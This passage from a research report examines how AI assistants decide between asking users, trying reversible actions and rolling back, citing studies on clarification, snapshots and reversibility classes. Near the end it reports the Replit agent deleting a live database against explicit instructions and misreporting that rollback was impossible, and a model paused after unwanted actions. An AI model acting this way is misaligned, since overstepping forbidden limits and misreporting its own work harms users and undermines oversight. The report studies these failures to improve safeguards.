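| Original instruction, retries with specific feedback | 0.730 | 0.774 | 0.727 |

GPT-5 did better with a clarified instruction than with bare retries, Kimi did better with the retries, and Claude did equally well with both. All three did best with specific feedback. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some ambiguities appear only while the agent is working, as happened in Petridis's example of a literature review.

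The comparison between clarified instructions and specific feedback is uneven, because clarified instructions had one attempt and specific feedback had up to six. Comparing retries after specific feedback with retries after a bare "no" is fairer, because both allowed the same number of attempts. In that comparison, specific feedback raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points for GPT-5, 4.2 for Claude and 10.4 for Kimi. This shows that explaining what went wrong helps more than a bare "no". It doesn't establish that waiting for a failure is better than asking beforehand.

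None of the agents asked a question. A language model produced the clarified instructions by reading the script that would check the result and adding the missing details, and people made a few corrections. One original instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using Google Scholar. The clarified version gave the file's location, the address of his profile and the order of the six columns, and the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. An agent would have had to ask excellent questions and get complete answers to learn as much.

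The simulated user who gave feedback had similar advantages. It saw what the agent had done and information from the evaluation, and could name a wrong value or file format in two to four sentences. A real user might notice only that the table looked odd, or notice nothing. Even the bare verdict came from the script that defined success, so the agent always learned when it had failed by that standard. Users who overlook mistakes would give less reliable feedback.

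The experiment therefore compares very good answers with very good corrections. Someone had also fixed the requirements before the agent started, so the experiment did not test users who discover a different preference when they see the finished table.

### Questions and a plan before the spreadsheet

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested questions and drafts with Microsoft Excel users. In "Plan Mode", the assistant asked clarifying questions, then showed a plan of up to seven steps, which the user could change before any work began. In "Act Mode", it started on the spreadsheet at once and the user corrected the result. Each of the 24 participants did one task in each mode. Some created a budget and a schedule, and the others used data to choose a holiday and a film.

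Participants directly answered 88 of the assistant's 99 questions. They expressed about as many distinct requirements with Plan Mode (6.5 on average) as with Act Mode (6.4), but at different times.

| Where new requirements came from | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned them unprompted | 46% | 64% |
| Answers to questions | 37% | 1% |
| Seeing the plan | 7% | Not applicable |
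| Seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

The questions seem to have brought out many of the requirements that people would otherwise have expressed as corrections. The plan itself brought out few, and only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first version. The other 14 may have left it alone because they had already answered the questions, because its seven sentences gave them little to react to, or because they trusted it too readily.

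With Plan Mode, participants spent an average of 1.4 turns correcting the spreadsheet, compared with 2.2 with Act Mode, and the assistant generated about a third less text and code. But the whole task took 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8. The final spreadsheets had similar features, and nearly everyone was very satisfied with them (22 people after using Plan Mode and 23 after using Act Mode).

Even so, participants generally preferred Plan Mode, especially for creating a spreadsheet from scratch. Many liked being able to edit the plan, although only two edited it directly. But the nine people who gave the most requirements at the start had less use for questions and enjoyed Act Mode more. Seven participants said they liked Act Mode because it made step-by-step changes easier or quicker. One called it "more natural and freestyle".

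The study is small, and only Plan Mode came with a demonstration of its special features, which may have made it seem more impressive. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which has since added Plan Mode to Excel. The tasks were familiar, and people could finish them in about 15 minutes. Most people know whether they pay rent and roughly when they get up, so they can answer questions about a budget or a schedule. Plan Mode might have helped less if the assistant had asked about unfamiliar choices.

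### Whether the user can answer

The experiments suggest that questions work better when users know the answer or can recognize it among the choices offered, and that examples work better when users would otherwise have to guess. In the earlier example of three folder plans, a correct answer about how the user looks for files was worth 9.00 on average, showing the best pair of drafts was worth 8.25, and using the compromise plan without asking was worth 6.00.

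Suppose she can answer correctly with probability $a$, and otherwise says that she doesn't know and receives the compromise plan. The question is then worth

$$9a + 6(1-a) = 6 + 3a$$

This exceeds 8.25 only if $a$ is above 0.75. If she picks an answer at random when she doesn't know, and the assistant believes her, $a$ has to be above about 0.82, because a confident wrong answer does more harm than "I don't know". Both thresholds assume she would always pick the better of two drafts. If she sometimes picked the wrong one, both thresholds would be lower.

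The assistant usually can't know $a$ in advance, since the same question is easy for one person and impossible for another. It can let the user decide, as Saracay's participants did when they chose between answering and asking for examples. The assistant could ask, "Do you look for files by client, by year or both, or would you like to see two versions?" If people who ask to see the versions have the same range of tastes as everyone else, this is worth

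$$9a + 8.25(1-a)$$

which is never less than showing the drafts straight away, apart from the extra turn. It works only if she realizes that she doesn't know. A user who confidently answers "by year", when all she wants is to keep old contracts out of the way, will never ask to see the alternative.

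## Making a trial action reversible

Unlike a draft tree, a trial can show the user whether the accounting software still finds the invoices, or whether a colleague with a client on the phone can find the right contract. It may also reveal who else depends on the folder, such as an outside bookkeeper who downloads the invoices every month.

Users can also catch mistakes by watching the assistant work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet assistant that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. In the paper's 16-person study, participants caught errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed.

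A trial closer to real use reveals more about what the user wants, but it is harder to reverse because it affects more people and programs. The assistant therefore has to decide how much of the real folder a trial should touch, and prepare a way to undo the trial's effects.

### Previews and copies

The most cautious choice is a preview, which lists the changes without making them. The assistant records where each of the four hundred files is and where it would go. The user reads the list, strikes out the moves she dislikes and approves the rest. If she closes the list, she has nothing to undo. But a preview is a detailed draft, so it can't show her what will break. It can also go out of date. If a colleague replaces a contract after the assistant has written the plan, the user will have approved moving a file that no longer exists. The assistant should check each file again before moving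 it.

The assistant can let the user try the arrangement by duplicating the folder and rearranging the duplicate, which she and a colleague then use for ordinary tasks. They can go back by deleting the copy, because the original never changed. Anything they saved in the copy is deleted too, unless someone transfers it first. A copy can also have effects outside the folder. If one of the spreadsheets contains a small program that emails clients, the duplicate may email the same clients.

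The user may approve a copy that behaves differently from the real folder. During the trial, the accounting software keeps reading invoices from the original folder, so it fails only when the real files move. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with similar gaps. The system runs an agent's commands in a temporary copy of the agent's workspace and blocks network access by default. Its sandbox snapshots save time by leaving out some folders, including the one where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. A test under these conditions may not show how a command would affect that history or how it would behave with a network connection.

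People may also behave differently in a copy. Colleagues who know their filing there won't count may not notice that the arrangement slows them down. If the team agrees, the assistant could then try the arrangement on one client's real files. This would expose a broken connection to the accounting software while only a few invoices were affected.

The opposite problem arises when a supposed sandbox is connected to real systems, so actions everyone believes are simulated have real effects.

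### Snapshots and rollback

If the assistant is going to move the real files, it can first take a snapshot of the folder's contents and structure. The user and her colleagues then work in the new arrangement. If they dislike it, the assistant rolls the folder back to the snapshot.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's working context together with its files, so that rewinding returns both to the same moment. Rewinding undoes later changes to files, restores deleted files and removes new ones, but it doesn't reverse network requests or changes in outside services.

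AgentRewind also gives the restored agent a summary of the attempt it abandoned. An assistant that is trying to learn what a user wants should similarly keep her correction when it restores the files. If it returned entirely to Monday's state, it would lose its record of what she disliked about the new folder and might propose the same arrangement again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks with two models. With both models, agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that kept repairing their work, started over after a failure, or had a safety program review each action. An automatic checker reported which requirement the agents had failed. The experiment therefore supports rewinding as a way to correct known faults, but it doesn't test whether trials reveal what users want.

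Rollback is harder when several people share the files. Suppose the assistant takes a snapshot on Monday and moves everything. On Tuesday a colleague corrects a contract and adds three invoices. On Wednesday the user asks for the old arrangement back. If the assistant restores Monday's snapshot, the colleague's correction and invoices disappear.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced this problem in *Can You Undo It?* with four versions of a text file. An agent edited each file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Restoring a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit protected the later edit but left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, did best, removing only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge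 changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports that restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tests in which later changes had to survive. This was inevitable because the snapshot was taken before those changes. Snapshots of only what the action had affected worked best, provided the system knew exactly what to save. For the shared folder, the assistant could record each file's old and new location and reverse only the moves. The contract would then return to its old place with the colleague's correction intact, and the three new invoices would survive. Someone might still have to decide where those invoices belong in the old arrangement.

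Snapshots also take time. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a delay of about 1.8 seconds per operation. At that rate, protecting each of four hundred moves would add 12 minutes. *Planarian* (2026) describes a faster system that copies data only when it is about to change. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every step added 1 percent to the running time, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots. Fast snapshots make it practical to save the folder after moving each client's files, so that the user can reject the arrangement for one client and keep the rest.

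### Holding changes back until the user commits

The assistant can also prepare all the changes and wait for approval before any take effect. Cordon does this by writing file changes to a shadow version, which the agent reads as though the changes were real while the actual workspace stays the same. It holds outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox and labels each one to help avoid sending it twice after a crash.

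In the folder example, the user could inspect the new folder tree and an unsent email announcing it to the team. If she commits, the assistant moves the files and sends the email. If she doesn't, it discards both, and her colleagues never receive a confusing message. Once the email has left the outbox, however, Cordon can only keep a record of it and help with any correction.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that contained a risky action, such as copying a secret from a log into an outgoing message. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around risks Cordon was designed to detect, so its perfect score probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. In a separate test, Cordon rolled back deliberate mistakes, and the agent passed all 15 checks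 of whether it could resume its work.

Holding actions back also limits what the user can learn, because her colleagues can't react to an arrangement they haven't seen. Some jobs stall because the assistant needs the result of one outgoing action to prepare the next. If it holds back a room booking, for example, it has no confirmation number to include in the invitations.

### Compensating for effects that remain

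The assistant needs a record of each effect that has already reached other people or outside services, and of an action that could offset it. If the user rejects the new folder after the team has received the announcement, a second email may not be enough, because anyone who has already sent a client a link to the new location will also have to send a corrected one.

Restoring local files is not enough when the assistant has used an outside service. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that starts a rented cloud server and then fails a later check. The rollback also has to include a request to the provider to shut the server down. A sandbox would therefore need a defined offsetting action for every outside request it allows.

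The offsetting action can itself fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A hotel's website might be down until after the refund deadline. The paper describes several recent recovery systems, including Planarian, which records offsetting actions for remote changes and runs them during a rollback. It concludes that none of these systems removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

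Rolling back an agent can even cause it to repeat an action that has already taken effect outside the system. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* that a restored agent may word a request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving service treats it as new. For example, an assistant restored to the moment before it emailed the team might email everyone again. To prevent this, it needs a list of sent messages that the rollback doesn't erase.

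### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's state from the state of the world. The agent's state consists of its context, beliefs and accumulated information, and the system can always restore it by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The state of the world includes moved files and sent messages, and the agent may be able to restore only part of it.

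Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world. An *idempotent* action, such as reading a file, doesn't change the world. A *reversible* action has an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the assistant can then delete. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. An *irreversible* action has no compensation, or none that is practical. The name "idempotent" is slightly misleading, because it usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is also true of deleting a file.

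They argue that an agent's ability to accommodate a change of mind depends on which actions it has already taken. If the user changes her instructions after the agent has only read and moved files, it can adapt easily. If it has sent an email that conflicts with the new instructions, better planning can't remove the need to correct it. This follows directly from the definitions, but it gives developers a reason to postpone actions with lasting effects or to build in a way to cancel them.

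Zhai and colleagues measure how adaptable a task is by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{|\{a \in A_T : \text{class}(a) \in \{I, R\}\}|}{|A_T|}$$

$A_T$ is the set of tools available for task $T$, and $I$ and $R$ are the idempotent and reversible classes. If the assistant has eight tools and six belong to these classes, $\rho(T)$ is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues claim that, on average, at least a share $1-\rho(T)$ of the agent's actions will have unavoidable negative consequences. That doesn't follow unless the agent uses the tools outside these classes often enough. If an assistant with these eight tools moves four hundred files and sends one email, only the email has such consequences, while the formula predicts at least 100 such actions.

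They also tested how an agent should respond when its instructions change halfway through a job. Agents used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report. The new instruction always contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. One method undid everything and started again. Another, called the Revision Absorber, went back only to the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instruction.

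| Method | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Earlier actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0.00 |
| Return to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the new instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0.00 |

A language model scored the quality of the results, and the difference between returning to the first conflict and starting again was small enough to be due to chance. Returning to the first conflict preserved far more completed work but used more computation, at about 137,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per run compared with 117,000 for starting again. Even agents that had all the instructions at the start averaged only 3.79, so changes of mind were not their only difficulty.

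### Five classes, and six actions

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. Their R1, "restorable", is stricter than Zhai's reversible class. It requires that the system has a full record of the earlier state, that the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. R2, "compensable", requires an offsetting action with a known and limited cost. R3, "hard to recover", covers cases where recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort, as well as changes to access rights. Zhai's scheme has no counterpart to R3.

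The table below applies both schemes to six actions.

| Action | Four classes | Five classes | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the folder for invoices | Idempotent | R0, no effect | The search tool also saves its results to a file |
| Moving a file within the folder | Reversible | R1, restorable | An outsider has already acted on the new location |
| Deleting a shared file without a backup | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | The user can restore an exact copy (R1), or has to ask an administrator to do it (R3) |
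| Removing a colleague's access | Reversible | R3, hard to recover | In the four-class scheme, a deadline the colleague missed would remain missed |
| Emailing a client | Compensable | R4, irreversible | The message is still in an outbox |
| Booking a refundable room | Compensable | R2, compensable | The refund deadline passes |

The two schemes differ most over the email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the assistant can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the client can't unlearn its contents. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it disclosed another client's fees. The classification should therefore depend on the content of the message as well as the tool used.

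Waghmare and Sufi treat incidental notifications more leniently. If the storage service automatically emails the team whenever a file moves, they classify the move by whether the assistant can put the file back, so it can count as restorable even though nobody can recall the email. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would choose a higher class. An assistant that relied on this label could tell the user that a trial was fully reversible even though it had triggered many emails to her colleagues.

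To see how the classes apply in practice, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They labelled 333 tools R0. Of the other 203, which could have an effect, 115 were R4 and only 31 were R1. They drafted these labels with help from AI, and the counts cover the tools available, not how often agents use them.

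The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, but he rated only two of the sampled tools R1. His review is not an independent check, because he is a co-author and had seen the AI's suggestions, but it does show how hard it is to call an action fully restorable without knowing who might see the result or who has permission to reverse it.

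Their tests with web browsers show that one action can belong to different classes in different settings. They typed text into a page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi also examined whether their classes would spare users unnecessary requests for approval. They applied the classes to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, together with a rule that treats some actions as riskier once the agent has read data. The system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In a separate set of attacks, it covered more of the harmful actions than the simpler rule did.

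Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score actions from 0 to 1 instead of sorting them into classes. Their system uses a handwritten list of which tools can undo which, and blocks an action if the weakest step in its recovery plan scores below 0.8. Across 18 combinations of models and customer-service tasks, average task scores rose in only eight. With the system, weaker models often improved at airline tasks, but stronger ones often got worse. A customer may want an action that such a system blocks, so reversibility alone isn't enough to decide whether the assistant should go ahead.

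### How common rollback is in research

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to persistent agents, which carry information from one session to the next. Only 27, or about 6 percent, described any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None from before 2025 included rollback, but 9.5 percent of those from 2026 did.

The count of 27 combines systems that restore an agent's memory, compensate for a partly finished job or undo an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last kind is even rarer. They also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it took. The survey covers only a selection of research, so it can't show how many commercial assistants have an undo button.

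Researchers have begun to test recovery separately from the ability to complete a task. *UndoBench* (2026) does this with 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, messaging and file storage.

### Undo and checkpoints in current assistants

Several coding assistants let users return to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains which of the agent's changes can be undone this way, and Anthropic separately lists the limits for its coding agent, Claude Code. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes the controls in its code editor, VS Code. Older documentation for the code editor Cursor and an AWS guide to its assistant Kiro describe similar features.

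| Product | What the user can restore | What the documentation excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that the agent changed with its own editing tools | Files changed by terminal commands |
| VS Code | A single edit, a whole file or all pending edits | Changes made by terminal commands, scripts or other untracked tools |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code, from automatic local snapshots | The user's manual edits |
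| Kiro | Files modified during the current session | Files outside the working directory, and checkpoints from earlier sessions |

A coding agent would probably use a terminal command to move four hundred files in the shared folder, and rewinding in Claude Code does not undo terminal commands. Before moving the files, the assistant would need to save a list of their old locations or make a copy of the folder to work in.

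Developers who build their own agents face similar limits. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), the rewind feature in Google's Agent Development Kit restores only data managed within the current session. It doesn't restore data stored for the user or the application as a whole, or anything in outside services.

Checkpoints can also fail to restore the files they are supposed to cover. In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply acknowledges a known bug in which the conversation returns to its earlier state while the files stay changed. A user who looked only at the chat would think the rollback had worked. The reply recommends saving the project in Git before a long session with the agent, so the user can restore the files from there.

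## When a trial is costly or cannot be undone

If the assistant guesses wrong about the shared folder, the user loses only a few minutes when there is a working checkpoint, but a checkpoint won't help if the assistant has emailed one client's fees to another. Before it acts, the assistant therefore has to weigh the trouble of asking the user a question against the harm a mistake could do, including any harm that would remain after the user corrected it.

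### A simple rule for asking or trying

The following rule is only an illustration, since an assistant would rarely know the numbers in it. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's guess is right, and $a$ the probability that the user can usefully answer a question about it. Asking takes effort $q$, and correcting a wrong trial takes effort $r$. A wrong trial has probability $u$ of doing lasting harm of size $L$.

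If the assistant tries first, the expected cost is

$$(1-p)(r+uL)$$

If it asks first, it always pays $q$. A useful answer then leads it to the right result, but without one it has to guess anyway, so the expected cost is

$$q + (1-a)(1-p)(r+uL)$$

Trying first is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

$$a(1-p)(r+uL) < q$$

The left side is the expected loss from the mistakes that a question would prevent. Suppose the guess has a 0.6 chance of being right, a question takes one minute, and correcting a wrong arrangement takes four.

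| Chance of a useful answer | Lasting harm | Left side, in minutes | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.8 | Try |
| 0.5 | 5 percent chance of losing 60 minutes | 1.4 | Ask |
| 1.0 | None | 1.6 | Ask |

In the second row, a 5 percent chance of losing an hour justifies a question that the user will answer only half the time. If the possible loss were 20 minutes instead, the two choices would take the same time on average. In the third row, nothing lasting can go wrong, but the assistant should still ask because the user is certain to know the answer.

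The rule assumes that the user notices a wrong trial and that one correction fixes it. People miss many errors in drafts, and those errors should be counted as lasting harm. The rule also assumes that the user is equally likely to be able to answer a question whether the assistant's guess is right or wrong. But the assistant may guess worst about matters she has never considered and so can't answer questions about. Asking would then prevent fewer mistakes than the rule predicts. Finally, the rule treats a one-in-twenty chance of losing an hour as no worse than a certain loss of three minutes, although many people would give up more than three minutes to avoid the risk.

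### Including the choice to do nothing

The rule compares only two choices, but the assistant might do better to do nothing. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), included this third choice in the design of LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When the user opened a message, it estimated the probability that she would want to use her calendar. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment that she could edit.

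Horvitz's method was to choose the response with the highest expected utility, given the probability that the user wanted the service. These utilities are invented to show how it works:

| Response | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below about 0.43, ask if it is between 0.43 and 0.71, and act if it is higher. If filling in an appointment also sent an invitation to a client, an unwanted appointment might have a utility of 0, and the threshold for acting would rise to about 0.78.

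The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so it is better to wait for stronger evidence then. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz described the design but did not test whether it helped people schedule meetings better.

A recent system estimates such values from language instead of a table. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe REVOIR, which uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to rate how well each possibility fits the conversation. The model then simulates her answers to a question and estimates how much better the assistant could do after hearing them. When users can correct the assistant, REVOIR simulates their corrections too. It asks only if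 $V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$, where

$$V^{\text{act}} = R^{\text{act}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{value after correction} - \text{cost of correction}\right]$$

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{value after the answer} - \text{cost of question and answer}\right]$$

Here $R^{\text{act}}$ is the expected reward from acting now, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the simulated replies. The simple rule makes a similar comparison, with one guess that is either right or wrong.

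Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. With a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, while it rose with every other method. More computation did not enable ordinary agents to adjust in this way. At higher reasoning settings, agents based on GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification, and their answers did not consistently improve.

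They also tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks in which the user could not correct the assistant afterwards, such as making an omelette for someone who avoids dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When it had other users' preferences as examples, it also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without those examples, it roughly matched that assistant while asking one eleventh as many questions.

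These results support trying first when mistakes are easy to correct. They don't test the effect of lasting harm, because the penalties in the factual task depended only on the length of the messages. REVOIR also plans only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that makes a better one possible later.

### The cost of closing off options

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nobody has a question to answer, because someone may learn something useful later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but people who develop it now can't restore it if they learn that it was more valuable untouched. Arrow and Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage when better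 information is on the way, even for someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to delete 60 old copies of contracts from the shared folder. Deleting them now would save the team 30 minutes of searching. But there is a 10 percent chance that the auditors will need them in March, and replacing them would take 200 minutes. The expected benefit of deleting them now is

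$$30 - 0.1 \times 200 = 10$$

If the only alternative were to keep the copies for good, the assistant should delete them. But it could also wait until the auditors have listed what they need. By then, deleting the copies would save only 25 minutes, because the team would have put up with the clutter for a while. The assistant would delete them only if the auditors didn't want them, which gives an expected benefit of

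$$0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$$

Waiting is therefore better by 12.5 minutes. If the auditors were never going to say what they needed, deleting the copies later would be worth only $25 - 20 = 5$ minutes, and the assistant should delete them now. By deleting the copies now, the assistant would give up the value of being able to use the new information, which is the difference between 22.5 and 5 minutes. Economists call this quasi-option value.

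The assistant often learns what users want by running a trial. If it archives the old copies where people can still retrieve them, it can see over the next few months whether anyone does. If it deletes them, it may also learn that someone needed them, but too late to help that person. The assistant can use what it learns from an irreversible action only in similar choices it has yet to make.

### Costs that undo does not repair

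An undo command can restore files, but not the time people spent looking for them. The earlier calculation counted only the user's four minutes, but a wrong trial can also waste colleagues' time. If five colleagues lose three minutes each, the total loss is 19 minutes. With a 0.5 chance of a useful answer and no lasting harm, the left side of the rule rises from 0.8 to 3.8, so the assistant should ask.

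Disclosed information is even harder to take back. Moving a list of fees into a subfolder that a client can open might take a second to reverse, but the client may already have read it.

A trial can also damage trust. If colleagues twice find the folder rearranged without warning, some may start keeping private copies of contracts. They won't stop just because the files are moved back, and the team may end up with several versions of each contract.

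The cost of reviewing drafts also grows when one correction isn't enough. Suppose each new attempt has the same probability $p$ of being right because the user's corrections reveal little. On average she will then see $(1-p)/p$ wrong attempts before the right one. Without lasting harm, trying first is cheaper only if

$$\frac{a(1-p)r}{p} < q$$

With the numbers in the first row of the table, the left side is now about 1.3 minutes instead of 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the chance of a right guess were only 0.2, the user would spend an average of 16 minutes on four wrong attempts. Drafts are worth repeating only if each correction makes the next guess better.

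A long run that goes wrong wastes the agent's work. Zhai and colleagues define the cost of changing an agent's instructions midway as the cost of compensating for its actions plus the value of the steps it has to abandon. They leave out the computing time already used because nothing the agent does next can recover it. Before the run starts, that time is still avoidable, so it matters when the user decides whether to answer a question now or let the agent work overnight on a guess.

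### A deleted database and a paused model

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit when the agent deleted a live database of records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

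Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* article on the incident when they warn that agents' mistakes can have "potentially irreversible consequences". By Lemkin's account, the deletion was reversible, but the agent thought it wasn't. It could as easily have made the opposite mistake and promised a rollback that didn't exist. An assistant may be wrong about what it can restore, so it should test recovery on a copy before a risky trial.

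Lemkin had already said that he wanted no changes, so a better estimate of what he wanted would not have been the right remedy either. The cost rule can help an assistant choose between asking and trying, but it applies only to actions that the user has permitted. If she has forbidden an action, the assistant shouldn't try it, however likely it thinks she is to approve of the result.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of models that work for long periods gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access and used the failures to develop new tests. Internal use made this a smaller trial than a public release would have been. Pausing a model prevents further actions, but anything it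 has already changed must be repaired separately.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions in which customers' agents used a tool, such as a program for editing files. Only 0.8 percent of these actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to be irreversible. About 80 percent of all the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement.

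Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the actions, and the company couldn't read the underlying records because of privacy rules. In checks on other data, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions with human involvement is probably lower than 73 percent. Claude also couldn't always tell a real action from a test. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files many times, so the sample gives such jobs a lot of weight.

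Even if few actions are irreversible, many jobs can include one. If each action in a 100-action job independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, about 55 percent of such jobs would include at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain kinds of jobs, such as customer service. Many of these actions are also exactly what the user asked for. If she wanted to send an email, being unable to unsend it does no harm.

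The 0.8 percent is a share of actions, not of tools. Waghmare and Sufi labelled about a fifth of their tools irreversible, but they defined "irreversible" differently, and agents may seldom use those tools.

Irreversible actions matter more as people stop approving each of an agent's actions in advance. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Stepping in works for file edits, which the user can stop and undo, but it is too late once the agent has sent an email. An assistant could therefore let users approve reversible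 actions automatically and still require approval for irreversible ones.

Claude Code stops to consult people, but not mainly because an action would be costly or hard to undo. When it stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to seek approval before an action in 11 percent. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

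### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, lists "controlling side effects" among the ways to reduce the impact of mistakes, along with expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions for a task are incomplete, the model should fill in details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

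Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" but warns against checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". Both instructions fit the cost rule, because a question is more useful when the assistant's guess is likely to be wrong and less useful when a mistake is easy to fix.

Under the constitution, Claude should not take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if someone asks for or approves them. The constitution sets no numerical threshold, so the assistant has to judge for itself how serious the harm could be. Sending an ordinary email is irreversible in one sense, but it would be absurd for an assistant to refuse to send one for that reason.

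### When the user cannot answer and the action cannot be undone

The cost rule fails when the user has no useful answer. If $a$ is zero, the left side is zero however large the lasting harm, so the rule always recommends trying. It does so because asking would waste time, even if the trial is unsafe. The assistant also has to check that the benefit of acting is greater than the expected loss from a mistake, $(1-p)(r+uL)$. If it isn't, the assistant should find another way to learn, or not act.

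Suppose the user is thinking of asking all 30 clients to upload their documents to the shared folder instead of emailing them. She can't say whether she wants this, because she doesn't know what it would be like or how the clients would take it. The assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would suit her. If it doesn't, she expects to spend 20 minutes on the phone with each client, clearing up the confusion. Emailing everyone now would therefore have an expected cost of

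$$0.4 \times 30 \times 20 = 240$$

minutes. It would also not be a trial action in the proper sense, since nobody can recall the emails.

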